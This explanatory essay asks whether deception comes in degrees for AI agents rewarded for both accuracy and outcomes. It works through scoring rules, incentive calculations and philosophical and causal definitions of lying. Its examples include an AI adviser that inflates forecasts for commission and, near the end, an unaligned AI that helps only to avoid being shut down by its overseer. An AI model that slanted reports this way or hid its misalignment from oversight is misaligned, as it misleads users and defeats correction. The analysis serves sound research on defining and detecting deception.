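# Is deception binary or graded? Defining honesty for AI agents with mixed objectives

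## What are honesty, lying and deception, and what about them could come in degrees?

Deception is misleading someone other than by accident. Honesty is, roughly, saying what one believes. Philosophers have argued over the exact definitions since Augustine wrote his treatise on lying. Artificial intelligence researchers have recently joined them because people now take advice and forecasts from AI systems whose answers they can't easily check. Most definitions classify a statement as either deceptive or not, but some measure deception on a scale. The choice matters most for statements that differ only slightly from what the speaker believes.

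Suppose a company uses an AI system to advise its customers, and a customer asks how likely a product is to work for her. The adviser estimates 60 per cent. The company rewards the adviser for accurate forecasts, but the adviser's reward also rises with the customer's confidence. It therefore answers "70 per cent", ten points above its own estimate. Did the adviser deceive the customer, or was it only somewhat dishonest?

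### The basic terms

An agent's credence in a claim is the probability it assigns to that claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The adviser's credence that the product will work is 0.6. Philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs at all, but the term can be used without settling that. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, represent a system's beliefs as a causal model of its surroundings and take no position on mind or consciousness. In the exchange above, the adviser is the sender, who knows something and sends a message, and the customer is the receiver, who reads the message and acts on it.

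A statement is truthful if it is true, and honest if the speaker believes it, even if it is false. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time. When they are wrong and he repeats their call, he is honest but not truthful. A second referee wrongly suspects that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he overrules their correct call with a wrong one. He is also honest, because he believes his call, even though he has poor grounds for it.

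A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true. The traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), adds that the speaker must intend the listener to believe the statement. But the philosopher Marsili reports in *Lying and Certainty* that most authors now think this intention usually accompanies lies but isn't necessary for them.

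Misleading someone means moving their beliefs away from the truth, and a true statement can do it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen the man, Mary has misled John without lying.

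She has also deceived him, because she meant him to draw that conclusion. The referee who repeated a bad call misled the crowd without deceiving anyone. Misleading someone becomes deception when the sender intends it or benefits from it, and definitions differ on which of these they require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that definitions also differ on whether a deceiver must aim to create a false belief or may merely keep someone from acquiring a true one.

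These definitions fit flat statements better than they fit probabilities. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives the value the agent thinks most likely. If the customer had asked "Will it work?", a plain "yes" would have been honest, since the adviser thinks success is likelier than failure. They add that a question about the agent's credence needs an adapted definition. The obvious adaptation makes "60 per cent" the honest answer to "How likely is it?" It is a little odd that the adviser's "70 per cent" fails this test when a plain "yes", which sounds more confident, would have passed the original one.

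Whether "70 per cent" is a lie depends on how one reads it. If it is a claim about the adviser's own estimate, the adviser believes it is false, so it is a lie. But it could also be a hedged assertion that the product will work. The adviser thinks that assertion is more likely true than false, and has only overstated its confidence. Marsili thinks words such as "probably" and "certainly" are usually read the second way, and he counts this kind of overstatement as misleading but not a lie. A number given in answer to "How likely?" is harder to read as a hedged assertion.

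### Paying for honest forecasts

A proper scoring rule is a payment for probability forecasts under which a forecaster earns the most, on average, by reporting their real credence. The best-known one is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who published it in a meteorological journal in 1950. For a single yes-or-no event it is a penalty:

penalty = (report − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the product works and 0 if it fails. A forecaster who gives the product a 0.6 probability of working can calculate the average penalty for any report by weighting the penalties for the two outcomes by 0.6 and 0.4.

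| Report | Penalty if it works | Penalty if it fails | Average penalty at credence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.6 lowers the penalty by 0.07 if the product works and raises it by 0.13 if the product fails. Weighted by the forecaster's credence of 0.6, these changes become a decrease of 0.042 and an increase of 0.052, so the exaggeration raises the average penalty by 0.01. Any report that differs from the forecaster's credence raises the average penalty, because for credence *p* and report *r* that penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when the report equals the credence.

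The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, a forecaster with credence 0.6 who reported *r* would expect a penalty of 0.6(1 − *r*) + 0.4*r*, or 0.6 − 0.2*r*. This falls as *r* rises, so the forecaster would minimise it by reporting 100 per cent. The rule would therefore encourage exaggeration even though it rewards accuracy in an ordinary sense.

Even under the Brier score, a small exaggeration adds little to the expected penalty. Overstating a probability by ten points adds 0.01, and overstating it by thirty points adds 0.09. If the adviser's commission for the extra confidence is worth more than 0.01 on the same scale, an adviser who believes 60 per cent does better by reporting 70 per cent, and the scoring rule no longer ensures an honest answer.

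### Six things that could come in degrees

The simplest thing that could come in degrees is how often an agent deceives. An adviser might inflate its figures for one customer in a hundred or for all of them, and this rate is graded even if each answer is classed only as deceptive or not. Some definitions of deception require repetition. To distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a system produces false content through error, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) look in their survey *AI Deception* for a false signal that recurs in similar situations, grows more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, and changes what the receiver does. By that standard, a single inflated figure is weak evidence of deception.

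The distance between the report and the belief is a separate matter, and for the adviser it is 0.1. Jung (2026), in *Gradual Lies*, defines the degree of a lie as the difference between how strongly the speaker asserts a claim and how strongly the speaker believes it. Phrases like "I'm not sure" weaken an assertion and "I swear" strengthens it. But if only the size of the gap counts, then "50 per cent" would be as much of a lie as "70 per cent", and few people would judge it so. Marsili imagines a political leader who believes with credence 0.75 that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. He could announce that it certainly has them (1) or that perhaps it has (0.5). Both are 0.25 away from his belief, yet the first seems more insincere. Marsili's explanation is that a stronger assertion commits the speaker more firmly to its truth, so breaking that commitment is more serious.

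The speaker's confidence that the claim is false can also vary. This differs slightly from the gap between report and belief, since adding "definitely" to a sentence widens the gap without changing the speaker's confidence. *Lying as a scalar phenomenon* (Marsili, 2014) describes a man who thinks it 60 per cent likely that his friend's cat is dead and tells the friend that it isn't. Marsili counts this as a lie, though a less insincere one than if the man had been certain. He sets the threshold for lying at the point where the speaker thinks the claim more likely false than true. The adviser thinks the product has only a 0.4 probability of failing, so by this standard it would not have lied if it had said "It will work".

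Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, argues against defining lying by any threshold in the speaker's confidence. Suppose a speaker has credence 0.51 in a claim and the listener has 0.5. The speaker asserts the claim outright, knowing that this will raise the listener's credence to 0.8. By Marsili's test, the speaker hasn't lied. But judged by the speaker's own credence, the listener's belief is now much less accurate, which Krauss thinks is what makes lying blameworthy. He compares the usual requirement that a liar must believe the claim false to a law that counts taking property as theft only if the property is worth at least $100.

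Krauss instead compares how far the listener's belief is from the truth before and after the message. He calls an increase in that distance "epistemic damage", and holds that a speaker lies only if they expect that trusting the statement would cause the listener some damage. Jung objects that this excludes bald-faced lies, which leave nobody worse informed because nobody believes them. The objection seems to fail, because Krauss made his condition depend on what would happen if the listener did trust the speaker, in order to stay neutral on such cases.

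More awkwardly, the measure implies that the same words from the same motive can harm one customer and help another. Suppose a customer takes the adviser's figure at face value and ends at 0.7. If she started at 0.6, the expected damage is 0.01, as in the table above. If she started at 0.5, it is zero, because the adviser considers 0.5 and 0.7 equally inaccurate. If she started at 0.4, she benefits. Any definition that measures change in belief therefore needs to specify a baseline.

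The influence of self-interest on the report could also come in degrees. Suppose a second adviser, also with credence 0.6, answers "70 per cent" because of a rounding fault. Its report is just as far from its belief, and its customer ends up with the same belief as the first adviser's customer. The two advisers differ in how their answers would change if the company abolished the commission. If the first adviser's answer would drop to 60, the commission accounted for all ten points, and if it would drop only to 65, the commission accounted for half of them.

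Finally, a case can be more or less typical of a concept. A penguin is a less typical bird than a robin, but it is still fully a bird. A seller who forges test results is a textbook deceiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case at the far edge of deception, in which a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", when both understand this to mean that she would rather not see him. The adviser falls somewhere between these two. People may well hesitate to call its answer deceptive, but this doesn't show that deception comes in degrees, because the answer might just be an unusual example of something that is either present or absent.

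A definition can be graded in one of these respects and binary in another. A driver is either over the speed limit or not, but the fine depends on how far over. Marsili, for example, holds that one statement can't sensibly be called more of a lie than another, but that speakers can be more or less sincere. In a later reply to Krauss, he keeps the yes-or-no test for lying (the speaker thinks the claim more likely false than true) and makes the blame depend on how badly the speaker violated the norm of sincerity. Someone who calls deception binary and someone who calls it graded may therefore agree about every case, if one is talking about whether a statement counts as deception and the other about how bad it is.

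People have mixed motives too, but in AI agents the mixture comes from training, because developers typically reward a system for several things at once. Friedl and colleagues point out that a system built to carry out real tasks will have a training objective that combines a reward for its answers with a reward for the task. Chen and colleagues list badly specified rewards among the sources of deception, and describe sycophancy, the habit of putting agreement with users ahead of accuracy, as one form it takes. An agent with a mixed objective, one that rewards both the accuracy of a report and the outcome the report brings about, has a reason to slant every answer slightly, perhaps by a few points, but no particular reason to tell an outright lie. The binary and graded definitions are most likely to disagree about slants of that size.

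## What does an agent report when it is rewarded partly for accuracy and partly for the outcome?

How far an adviser slants its figures depends on how its reward combines accuracy with the outcome. Write *p* for the adviser's credence and *q* for the probability it reports. The simplest mixed objective is a weighted average:

J(*q*) = (1 − *w*) × S(*q*) + *w* × U(*q*)

S(*q*) is the accuracy score the adviser expects for reporting *q*, given its own credence. U(*q*) is what it expects to gain from the report's effect, such as a commission. The self-interest weight *w* runs from 0, where only the score counts, to 1, where only the gain counts. The calculations below assume that the adviser picks the report that maximizes J, which a trained system may do only roughly.

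### A commission that rises with confidence

Suppose the company uses the Brier score, and the commission rises in a straight line with the customer's confidence. If she takes the adviser's figure at face value, the commission is *kq*, where *k* is the amount the adviser would earn by making her certain. The Brier penalty enters with a minus sign:

J(*q*) = −(1 − *w*) × [*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²] + *wkq*

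As the report rises, the commission term grows at the constant rate *wk*. The accuracy term worsens at the rate 2(1 − *w*)(*q* − *p*), which is zero at the honest report and increases with the size of the exaggeration. The adviser therefore exaggerates until the two rates are equal:

best report = *p* + *wk* / (2(1 − *w*))

If this exceeds 1, the adviser reports 1. The table applies the formula to the adviser from the opening example, with a credence of 0.6 and *k* = 0.2. The last column uses a different proper scoring rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

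| Self-interest weight | Best report, Brier score | Best report, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.25 | 0.633 | 0.616 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.646 |
| 0.75 | 0.900 | 0.721 |
| 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.841 |

With this kind of commission, any self-interest produces some exaggeration, because a small departure from the truth barely lowers the accuracy score. Under the Brier score, the exaggeration grows faster than the weight on self-interest. Raising the weight from 0.25 to 0.5 adds about seven points, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 adds twenty.

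The log score gives a different answer because it charges differently for errors. The best report now satisfies

*q* − *p* = (*wk* / (1 − *w*)) × *q*(1 − *q*)

At *w* = 0.5 this becomes *q*² + 4*q* − 3 = 0, so *q* = √7 − 2, or about 0.646. The adviser exaggerates by less than half as much as under the Brier score with the same weight, because near a credence of 0.6 the log score penalises a small error about twice as heavily. Under the log score the adviser also never reports certainty, because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite. The gap between the two scores' results is larger for unlikely events. If the adviser thinks the product has a 10 per cent chance of working, it reports 20 per cent under the Brier score and about 12 per cent under the log score.

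The weight therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the scoring rule and its units. Doubling every Brier penalty would halve the exaggeration at every weight in the table, as long as the adviser's report stays short of certainty. An adviser with *w* = 0.5 isn't "half dishonest", because the amount it exaggerates depends on the scale of the penalties as well as the weight.

### A commission that depends on a sale

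Often the adviser's gain depends on a decision. Suppose the customer buys only if the adviser puts the probability at 0.8 or above, and the sale is worth 0.1 to the adviser. A report of 0.7 now costs accuracy and earns nothing. The only exaggeration worth considering is 0.8, the smallest one that makes the sale. Under the Brier score it adds (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 to the expected penalty, so the adviser prefers it to honesty when

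0.1*w* > 0.04(1 − *w*)

This holds when *w* is above 2/7, or about 0.286. The adviser reports exactly 0.6 below that weight and 0.8 above it. The report stays at 0.8 even as the weight approaches 1, because the customer is already buying. Under the log score, the jump comes at a weight of about 0.51.

So a gradual change in an agent's motives can produce a sudden change in its behavior. Two advisers with weights of 0.28 and 0.29 have almost the same motives, yet one is completely honest and the other overstates by twenty points. The honest adviser is also less reliable than it looks, because it would exaggerate if a sale were worth 0.11 instead of 0.10. Abolishing the commission would not reveal this, since the adviser's figures would stay the same, as if self-interest had no influence on it.

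The report also changes abruptly with the adviser's credence. At *w* = 0.5, the adviser will raise its figure by up to √0.1, or about 0.316, to reach the cutoff. It therefore says "80 per cent" whenever its credence lies between about 0.484 and 0.8, and otherwise reports its credence honestly. A customer can take "45 per cent" as the adviser's actual credence, but learns from "80 per cent" only that the credence is somewhere between about 48 and 80 per cent. At the same weight, the straight-line commission instead leads the adviser to add ten points to every figure up to 90 per cent.

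### Weights, limits and tie-breakers

A designer could also combine the two aims without a weight, by letting the adviser earn as much commission as it can provided its report stays within some limit of inaccuracy. If the limit is a squared error of 0.01, an adviser with credence 0.6 may report anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and it will report 0.7. The weighted adviser with *w* = 0.5 also reports 0.7, so nobody could tell from the report alone which objective produced it.

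Another alternative, which economists have studied in some detail, is to treat honesty as a tie-breaker. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, call a person partially honest if they strictly prefer telling the truth whenever it leads to an outcome at least as good for them as lying would. When lying leads to a better outcome, such a person lies. The definition only distinguishes true messages from false ones, so it gives the person no reason to prefer a small lie to a large one.

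The three objectives separate once the commission changes. In the table, the adviser's credence is 0.6 throughout.

| Objective | Commission of 0.2*q* | Commission of 0.4*q* | Sale worth 0.1, at 0.8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.5 (Brier) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Squared error of at most 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Honesty as a tie-breaker | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 or above |

The entry of 0.6 also assumes that the limited adviser breaks ties in favour of accuracy. The adviser can't reach 0.8, so every report it is allowed to give earns nothing, and it has no other reason to choose the honest one.

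A limit protects the customer best when the stakes are high, because no commission can push the report past it. It works badly when the stakes are trivial, because the limited adviser overstates by the full ten points for any commission that rises with her confidence, however small. The weighted adviser would add only half a point for a commission of 0.01*q*. Estimating a weight from an AI system's answers, as some tests of language models do, therefore requires varying the stakes and measuring how the answers change.

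An adviser that uses honesty only as a tie-breaker will say "100 per cent" for either of the rising commissions, and few people would call it honest. But Dutta and Sen show that even this weak preference can have a strong effect in a group. In their model, a planner wants to choose an outcome that depends on a fact that everyone in the group knows but the planner doesn't. Each member announces the fact, an outcome and a whole number. If all of them, or all but one, announce the same fact together with an outcome that suits it, the planner carries out that outcome. Otherwise the member with the highest number chooses.

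Suppose everyone tells the same lie. No single member can change the result by reporting something else, so a partially honest member loses nothing by telling the truth and will do so, which makes the shared lie unstable. Dutta and Sen prove that with three or more people, one partially honest member is enough for the planner to achieve any goal that meets a mild condition, even if the planner doesn't know who that member is. The condition is that any outcome that all members, or all but one, rank first must be acceptable under the goal. The results are weaker with only two people.

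This works because the planner ensures that no one person's lie makes a difference. The adviser's figure, however, alone determines whether the customer buys. For the adviser, a more useful assumption, which Dutta and Sen attribute to Matsushima, is that agents lose a small amount of utility whenever they lie. Such an agent will pass up a small gain to stay honest, as the weighted adviser does below its cutoff. Economists also use this kind of utility loss to study what happens when the listener expects the lie.

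### Paying an expert to ignore a stake

The person who needs the forecast could change what she pays for it instead of changing what the adviser cares about. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) works out how. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if the local weather forecaster says rain is too likely. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

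Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is 50 per cent or more. The forecaster's credence in rain is 0.4, and the kickback is worth 0.05 in the same units as the Brier score. Reporting 0.5 instead of 0.4 worsens her expected score by 0.01 but earns her the kickback of 0.05. She therefore announces a 50 per cent chance of rain, and the mayor rents the hall even though not renting it would have been better for the mayor.

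Boutilier proposes deducting the kickback from the forecaster's pay. The mayor starts with a proper scoring rule and subtracts whatever her choice of venue is worth to the forecaster. If the mayor rents the hall, the forecaster collects 0.05 from her relative and loses 0.05 from her fee. The forecaster's total is the plain Brier score whichever venue the mayor picks, so she does best by reporting 0.4. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the expert's stake in the decision her report brings about.

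He starts from a more generous rule that nearly works. To compensate the forecaster for honesty, the mayor could pay her the difference between what her favourite decision would have earned her and what the actual decision did. A forecaster who always prefers the hall would then end up with 0.05 no matter what she said, so she would have no reason to lie but also no reason to be accurate. His final rule therefore combines a deduction that removes the temptation to lie with a proper score that rewards accuracy.

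The mayor has to know how much each decision is worth to the forecaster, including any way that value depends on the weather. She doesn't have to reveal her threshold. It is enough to publish the scoring rule and promise to deduct whatever her decision is worth to the forecaster, as long as the forecaster can check the decision afterwards. Keeping the threshold secret doesn't replace the deduction, because a forecaster who can roughly guess the threshold will still raise a forecast that falls just short of it.

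The forecaster must also be willing to take part. If the deduction makes her expected fee negative, she will refuse unless the mayor can compel her. She may refuse even if her expected fee is never negative, because a forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway would rather say nothing and keep the kickback. To prevent this, the mayor must make an honest forecaster at least as well off as she would be under her favourite decision, which in the worst case costs as much as her largest possible stake. Boutilier concludes that a decision-maker should look for experts whose interests match the decision-maker's, whose stakes are small, or who can't refuse.

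In practice the mayor will know the kickback only approximately. Suppose she knows each of the forecaster's stakes to within a range 0.01 wide, and always deducts the bottom of the range. The forecaster can then gain at most 0.01 by misreporting. The Brier penalty for a ten-point exaggeration is also only 0.01, so the mayor can't rule one out. To limit the exaggeration to one point, she would need to know the stakes to within 0.0001. A misreport harms the mayor less than it harms the forecast, because it affects her only if it changes her decision, and near the threshold she is almost indifferent between the park and the hall. Boutilier therefore suggests scoring rules that punish errors most severely around the thresholds where a wrong decision would do serious harm.

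The scheme becomes costly with several experts. In an ordinary prediction market of this type, each expert replaces the previous forecast and pays the previous expert's score, so the organiser pays only for the last forecast. An expert with a stake in the decision might not find it worthwhile to replace the existing forecast, because she may prefer the decision it would produce. The organiser then has to subsidise the experts, and Boutilier finds that the subsidy grows with their number even if they all want the same thing.

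Deducting the stake makes most sense if the stake comes from outside, like the kickback. The company in the opening example pays the commission itself, so it could get the same effect by abolishing it. Presumably it doesn't want to, because the commission is meant to encourage sales.

### Slanted forecasts without a commission

Forecasters also misreport when they have no interest in what the listener believes or does, and the best-known case is competitions. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who assign an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, with a prize for whoever gets the better score. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she instead reports a figure above 0.9, which she believes is too high, she wins whenever the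 event happens, and by her own estimate her chance of the prize rises to 0.8.

Andrew Landgraf reasoned this way when he won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to predict the results of American college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. According to Witkowski and colleagues, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) had earlier modelled two forecasters who each received a mixture of a proper score and a bonus for beating the other, with a parameter to set the balance. This is the mixed objective J with the bonus in place of the commission, and it typically led to forecasts more extreme than the forecasters' beliefs.

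The distortion can survive even in a contest designed to remove it. Witkowski and colleagues work through a case with four forecasters who all initially give an event a 50 per cent chance. Each then receives a private hint, which is right 80 per cent of the time for the one expert and 70 per cent of the time for the other three. The organiser awards the prize by a lottery in which a better Brier score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning, but differences in score count for more when the other forecasters have reported high probabilities.

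The expert's hint is favourable, so her credence is 0.8. She reasons that if the event is going to happen, the others have probably had favourable hints too and will report high figures, and her own score will then count for more. On average it counts with a weight of 0.6 if the event happens and 0.448 if it doesn't. Her best report is the one that minimises

0.8 × 0.6 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.2 × 0.448 × *q*²

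The solution is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.0896), or about 0.843. She reports a probability four points higher than she believes, even though she is the best-informed person in the contest and doesn't care whether the event happens.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can make honesty strictly best for every forecaster only if it picks the winner partly by chance. They propose a lottery in which each of *n* forecasters wins with probability 1/*n*, plus 1/*n* times the difference between her own score and the average score of the others. Her report can't affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting her true belief. But skill has little effect on who wins on any one question. In their two-person example, honest reports of 0.8 and 0.9 give winning chances of 48.5 and 51.5 per cent if the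 event happens. To make skill matter more, they suggest holding a separate lottery for each of many independent events and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries.

Delayed payment distorts forecasts in the same way as the expert's contest, by making errors count for more under one outcome than under the other. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) gives the example of a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. If she wins the second, she wins the match, and a forecaster who predicted her victory is paid at once. She can lose the match only in the third game. An impatient forecaster cares more about the score for an Alice win, which might be paid early, and so reports too high a probability that Alice will win.

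Let *e* be the probability that Alice wins early, and let *d* be the extra value of immediate payment, so that *d* = 1 means it is worth twice as much as payment after the third game. Under the Brier score the best report is

(*p* + *ed*) / (1 + *ed*)

If *e* = 1/3 and *d* = 1, a forecaster whose credence in Alice's victory is 0.6 reports exactly 0.7. The adviser reported the same number at *w* = 0.5, but the forecaster has no commission and no customer to persuade. If the question were whether Alice's opponent will win, the same impatience would make the forecast too low.

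Hoga and Lehmann looked for the effect in data from Metaculus, a website that awards points for accurate forecasts. For each of 202 active forecasters, they compared answers to questions that settle on a fixed date, such as who wins an election, with answers to questions that can settle as "yes" at any time before a deadline. They adjusted for differences in topic. For events that happened 30 per cent of the time, the average forecast was 32.9 per cent on fixed-date questions and 36.4 per cent on questions that could settle early. For events that happened 70 per cent of the time, the average forecast on questions that could settle early was 79 per cent.

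The pattern is clear, but impatience probably doesn't fully explain it. By the formula above, which also holds for the log score that Metaculus uses, a forecaster who believes 70 per cent will report 79 only if she values points for an early "yes" about 1.6 times as much as points at the deadline. The median forecast in the data had a horizon of 118 days, so she would have to be extremely impatient. People may simply overestimate how soon things will change. Hoga and Lehmann consider this bias unlikely, because forecasts are too low on a small set of questions that ask whether something will *not* happen. But people who expect too much change would also underestimate the chance that nothing happens, so the reversal doesn't rule out this bias.

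Their preferred remedy is to ask about a fixed date and wait until then to pay, though this loses some information about timing. An organiser could also increase later rewards to offset impatience, but she would need to know how impatient each forecaster was, much as Boutilier's mayor has to know the size of the kickback.

A forecaster can also have a financial stake in the event itself. If she owns shares in the product's manufacturer that pay more when the product works, her report doesn't change what they pay. U is therefore the same for every *q*, and she will report honestly if she cares only about her average earnings. If she is cautious, she may insure herself by reporting a lower probability that the product will work, so that she scores well if her shares do badly. Suppose her satisfaction grows with the square root of her total winnings, she receives one point minus her Brier penalty,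 and her credence is 0.6. Without shares, she reports about 0.58, because caution alone moves her report towards 0.5. With shares that pay another point if the product works, she reports about 0.50. A stake in the product's success therefore lowers her forecast, whereas a stake in the customer's confidence raised the adviser's.

Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only for a forecaster who wants to maximise her average score. In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) used theory and experiments to study how people's reports change when they have a stake in the outcome, are paid more, or can hedge by other means. They found complex distortions in the reports and doubt that proper scoring rules can recover honest beliefs in general economic settings.

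They also assume that the forecast doesn't influence the event. Suppose the product is a course of exercises that works better for customers who believe in it, and that when the adviser reports *q* and the customer believes it, the probability of success is 0.3 + 0.5*q*. Only a report of 0.6 matches the probability it creates. Even without the commission, when *w* = 0 and the adviser cares only about its Brier score, its expected penalty is 0.3 − 0.1*q*, which is 0.24 for the accurate report of 0.6 and 0.20 for a report of 1. The adviser therefore tells the customer that success is certain, while expecting the exercises to fail one time in five.

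It does so because confident customers are easier to predict, and the Brier score rewards predictability as well as honesty. If the customer's belief had less influence, for example with a success probability of 0.48 + 0.2*q*, the best report would be about 0.633 and the resulting probability about 0.607. Boutilier mentions related work by Shi and colleagues on experts who can change the odds after reporting. These experts need an extra payment to keep them from changing the odds in ways that harm the person who asked for the forecast.

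## Which definitions make deception all-or-nothing, and why?

An adviser can slant a figure by any amount, but most definitions of deception classify a case only as deceptive or not, because they list conditions that it either meets or fails. Some conditions are binary by nature, such as whether a claim is true, while others set a threshold on something that varies by degree, such as confidence.

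### The traditional analysis

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional definition of deceiving someone is intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Philosophers call "deceive" a success verb, meaning that a liar whom nobody believes hasn't deceived anyone. The definition also excludes misleading someone by accident, as a referee might through an honest mistake.

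Later definitions adjust the conditions without introducing degrees. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous. Under the traditional definition, he didn't deceive her, because he didn't believe his claim was false. Under the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition he did, because it requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim. James Edwin Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, adds that the deceiver must cause the belief by producing evidence. So writing a book of false proofs to convince a man that vampires exist counts as deception, but operating on his brain to give him the same belief doesn't.

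Applying this analysis to the adviser that believes 60 per cent and says 70 requires a particular false belief, and the obvious candidate is the customer's belief that the product will work. Under the traditional definition, the adviser doesn't deceive her, because it doesn't believe that the product will fail. Carson's version gives no clear answer, because it doesn't specify whether a credence of 0.6 counts as belief. The verdict would also depend on luck, because if the product works, the customer's belief was true and nobody deceived her.

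A better candidate is the belief that the adviser's estimate is 70 per cent. The customer believes this outright because the adviser said so, and the adviser knows it is false. If the adviser also intended her to believe it, every condition holds and the adviser has deceived her about its estimate. Saying "61 per cent" would have deceived her just as fully. The analysis can therefore handle probabilities, but only as the subject of true or false beliefs, so the size of the error makes no difference.

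Some deceivers don't try to create a false belief. In a case Marsili discusses, Pietro has won a lottery and is about to post his ticket to the right address. Luca wants to steal the ticket, so he tells Pietro he thinks the address is different. He wants Pietro to become just unsure enough to go out and check, leaving the ticket behind. If Pietro believed him, he would post the ticket to the wrong place. Marsili thinks Luca intends to deceive, because making someone less sure of a truth can deceive them. If so, the traditional definition is too narrow. Widening it to cover any intended move away from the truth would keep it a yes-or-no definition, but then even an intended one-point drop in someone's confidence in the truth would count.

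### Reading beliefs and intentions off behavior

It is unclear how to apply these conditions to AI systems, because people disagree about whether such systems have beliefs or intentions. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) offers a definition that mentions neither. The paper represents a situation as a game diagram showing chance events and each player's decisions and payoffs. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into a decision comes from something the player knows when deciding.

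In their main example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned, meaning it shares its overseer's goals, or unaligned. Only the system knows which it is. The system chooses whether to help people, and the overseer then chooses whether to shut it down. An aligned system gains 1 point by helping and loses 1 by not helping, and these payoffs are reversed for an unaligned system. Either kind gains 10 points if it stays on and loses 10 if shut down. The overseer wants to shut down only unaligned systems.

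If each system did what it preferred, the overseer could shut down the ones that didn't help. An unaligned system therefore does better by helping, because it gives up 2 points to avoid losing 20. Aligned and unaligned systems then both help, and the overseer leaves both on. Neither the overseer nor the systems can gain by changing strategy alone.

Ward and colleagues test this outcome for an incentive to deceive by making three comparisons. First, they ask whether the overseer would have chosen differently if the system had used a worse strategy, such as helping only when aligned. Second, they ask whether the system's strategy would still influence his choice if he could see directly whether the system is aligned. If not, the influence must have worked through what he knew about alignment. Third, they compare his actual choice with the one he would make if he could see the truth. He would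 shut down the unaligned systems, but he shuts down none, so the system has an incentive to deceive him.

In each comparison, Ward and colleagues count two choices as the same only if they differ with probability zero. An overseer who errs once in a million games therefore gets the same verdict as one who errs in half of them. The definition also doesn't require anyone's beliefs to change. Because both kinds of system help, the overseer learns nothing and still thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the system is aligned, but the system counts as deceptive because it has hidden the truth.

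This definition includes deception that is only a side effect, as in another of the paper's examples, where an AI system has an incentive to deceive a person because it pursues accurate predictions. A later paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy* by Ward, Belardinelli, Toni and colleagues (2023), excludes such cases by restoring belief and intention to the definition, both defined through behavior. It uses structural causal games, in which background variables contain all the randomness. Once those variables are fixed, the players' strategies determine everything else, so one can ask what would have happened in the same case if a player had acted differently.

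In this framework, a sender deceives a receiver about a claim if the claim is false, the receiver believes it, the sender doesn't, and the sender intentionally caused the receiver's decision. A player believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. By this definition, the overseer who leaves an unaligned system on believes that the system is aligned, even if he would put the probability at only 50%.

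The test for intention compares the sender's options with and without a guarantee that the receiver will make the same decision whatever the sender does. The sender acted in order to bring about that decision if some other action would be at least as good for the sender with the guarantee, but worse without it. An unaligned system that was guaranteed to stay on would stop helping, because that would earn it 11 points instead of 9, so it helps in order to stay on. If the system were rewarded only for helping, it would help with or without the guarantee, and any wrong conclusion the overseer drew would be a side effect rather than deception.

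We can apply the same test to the adviser from the opening example. With a self-interest weight of 0.5 and a commission of 0.2 times the customer's confidence, it scores −0.055 by reporting 0.7 and −0.060 by reporting 0.6. If the customer's confidence would be 0.7 whatever the adviser said, reporting 0.6 would score −0.050, which is better than the −0.055 for reporting 0.7. The adviser would then report honestly, so it exaggerates in order to raise her confidence.

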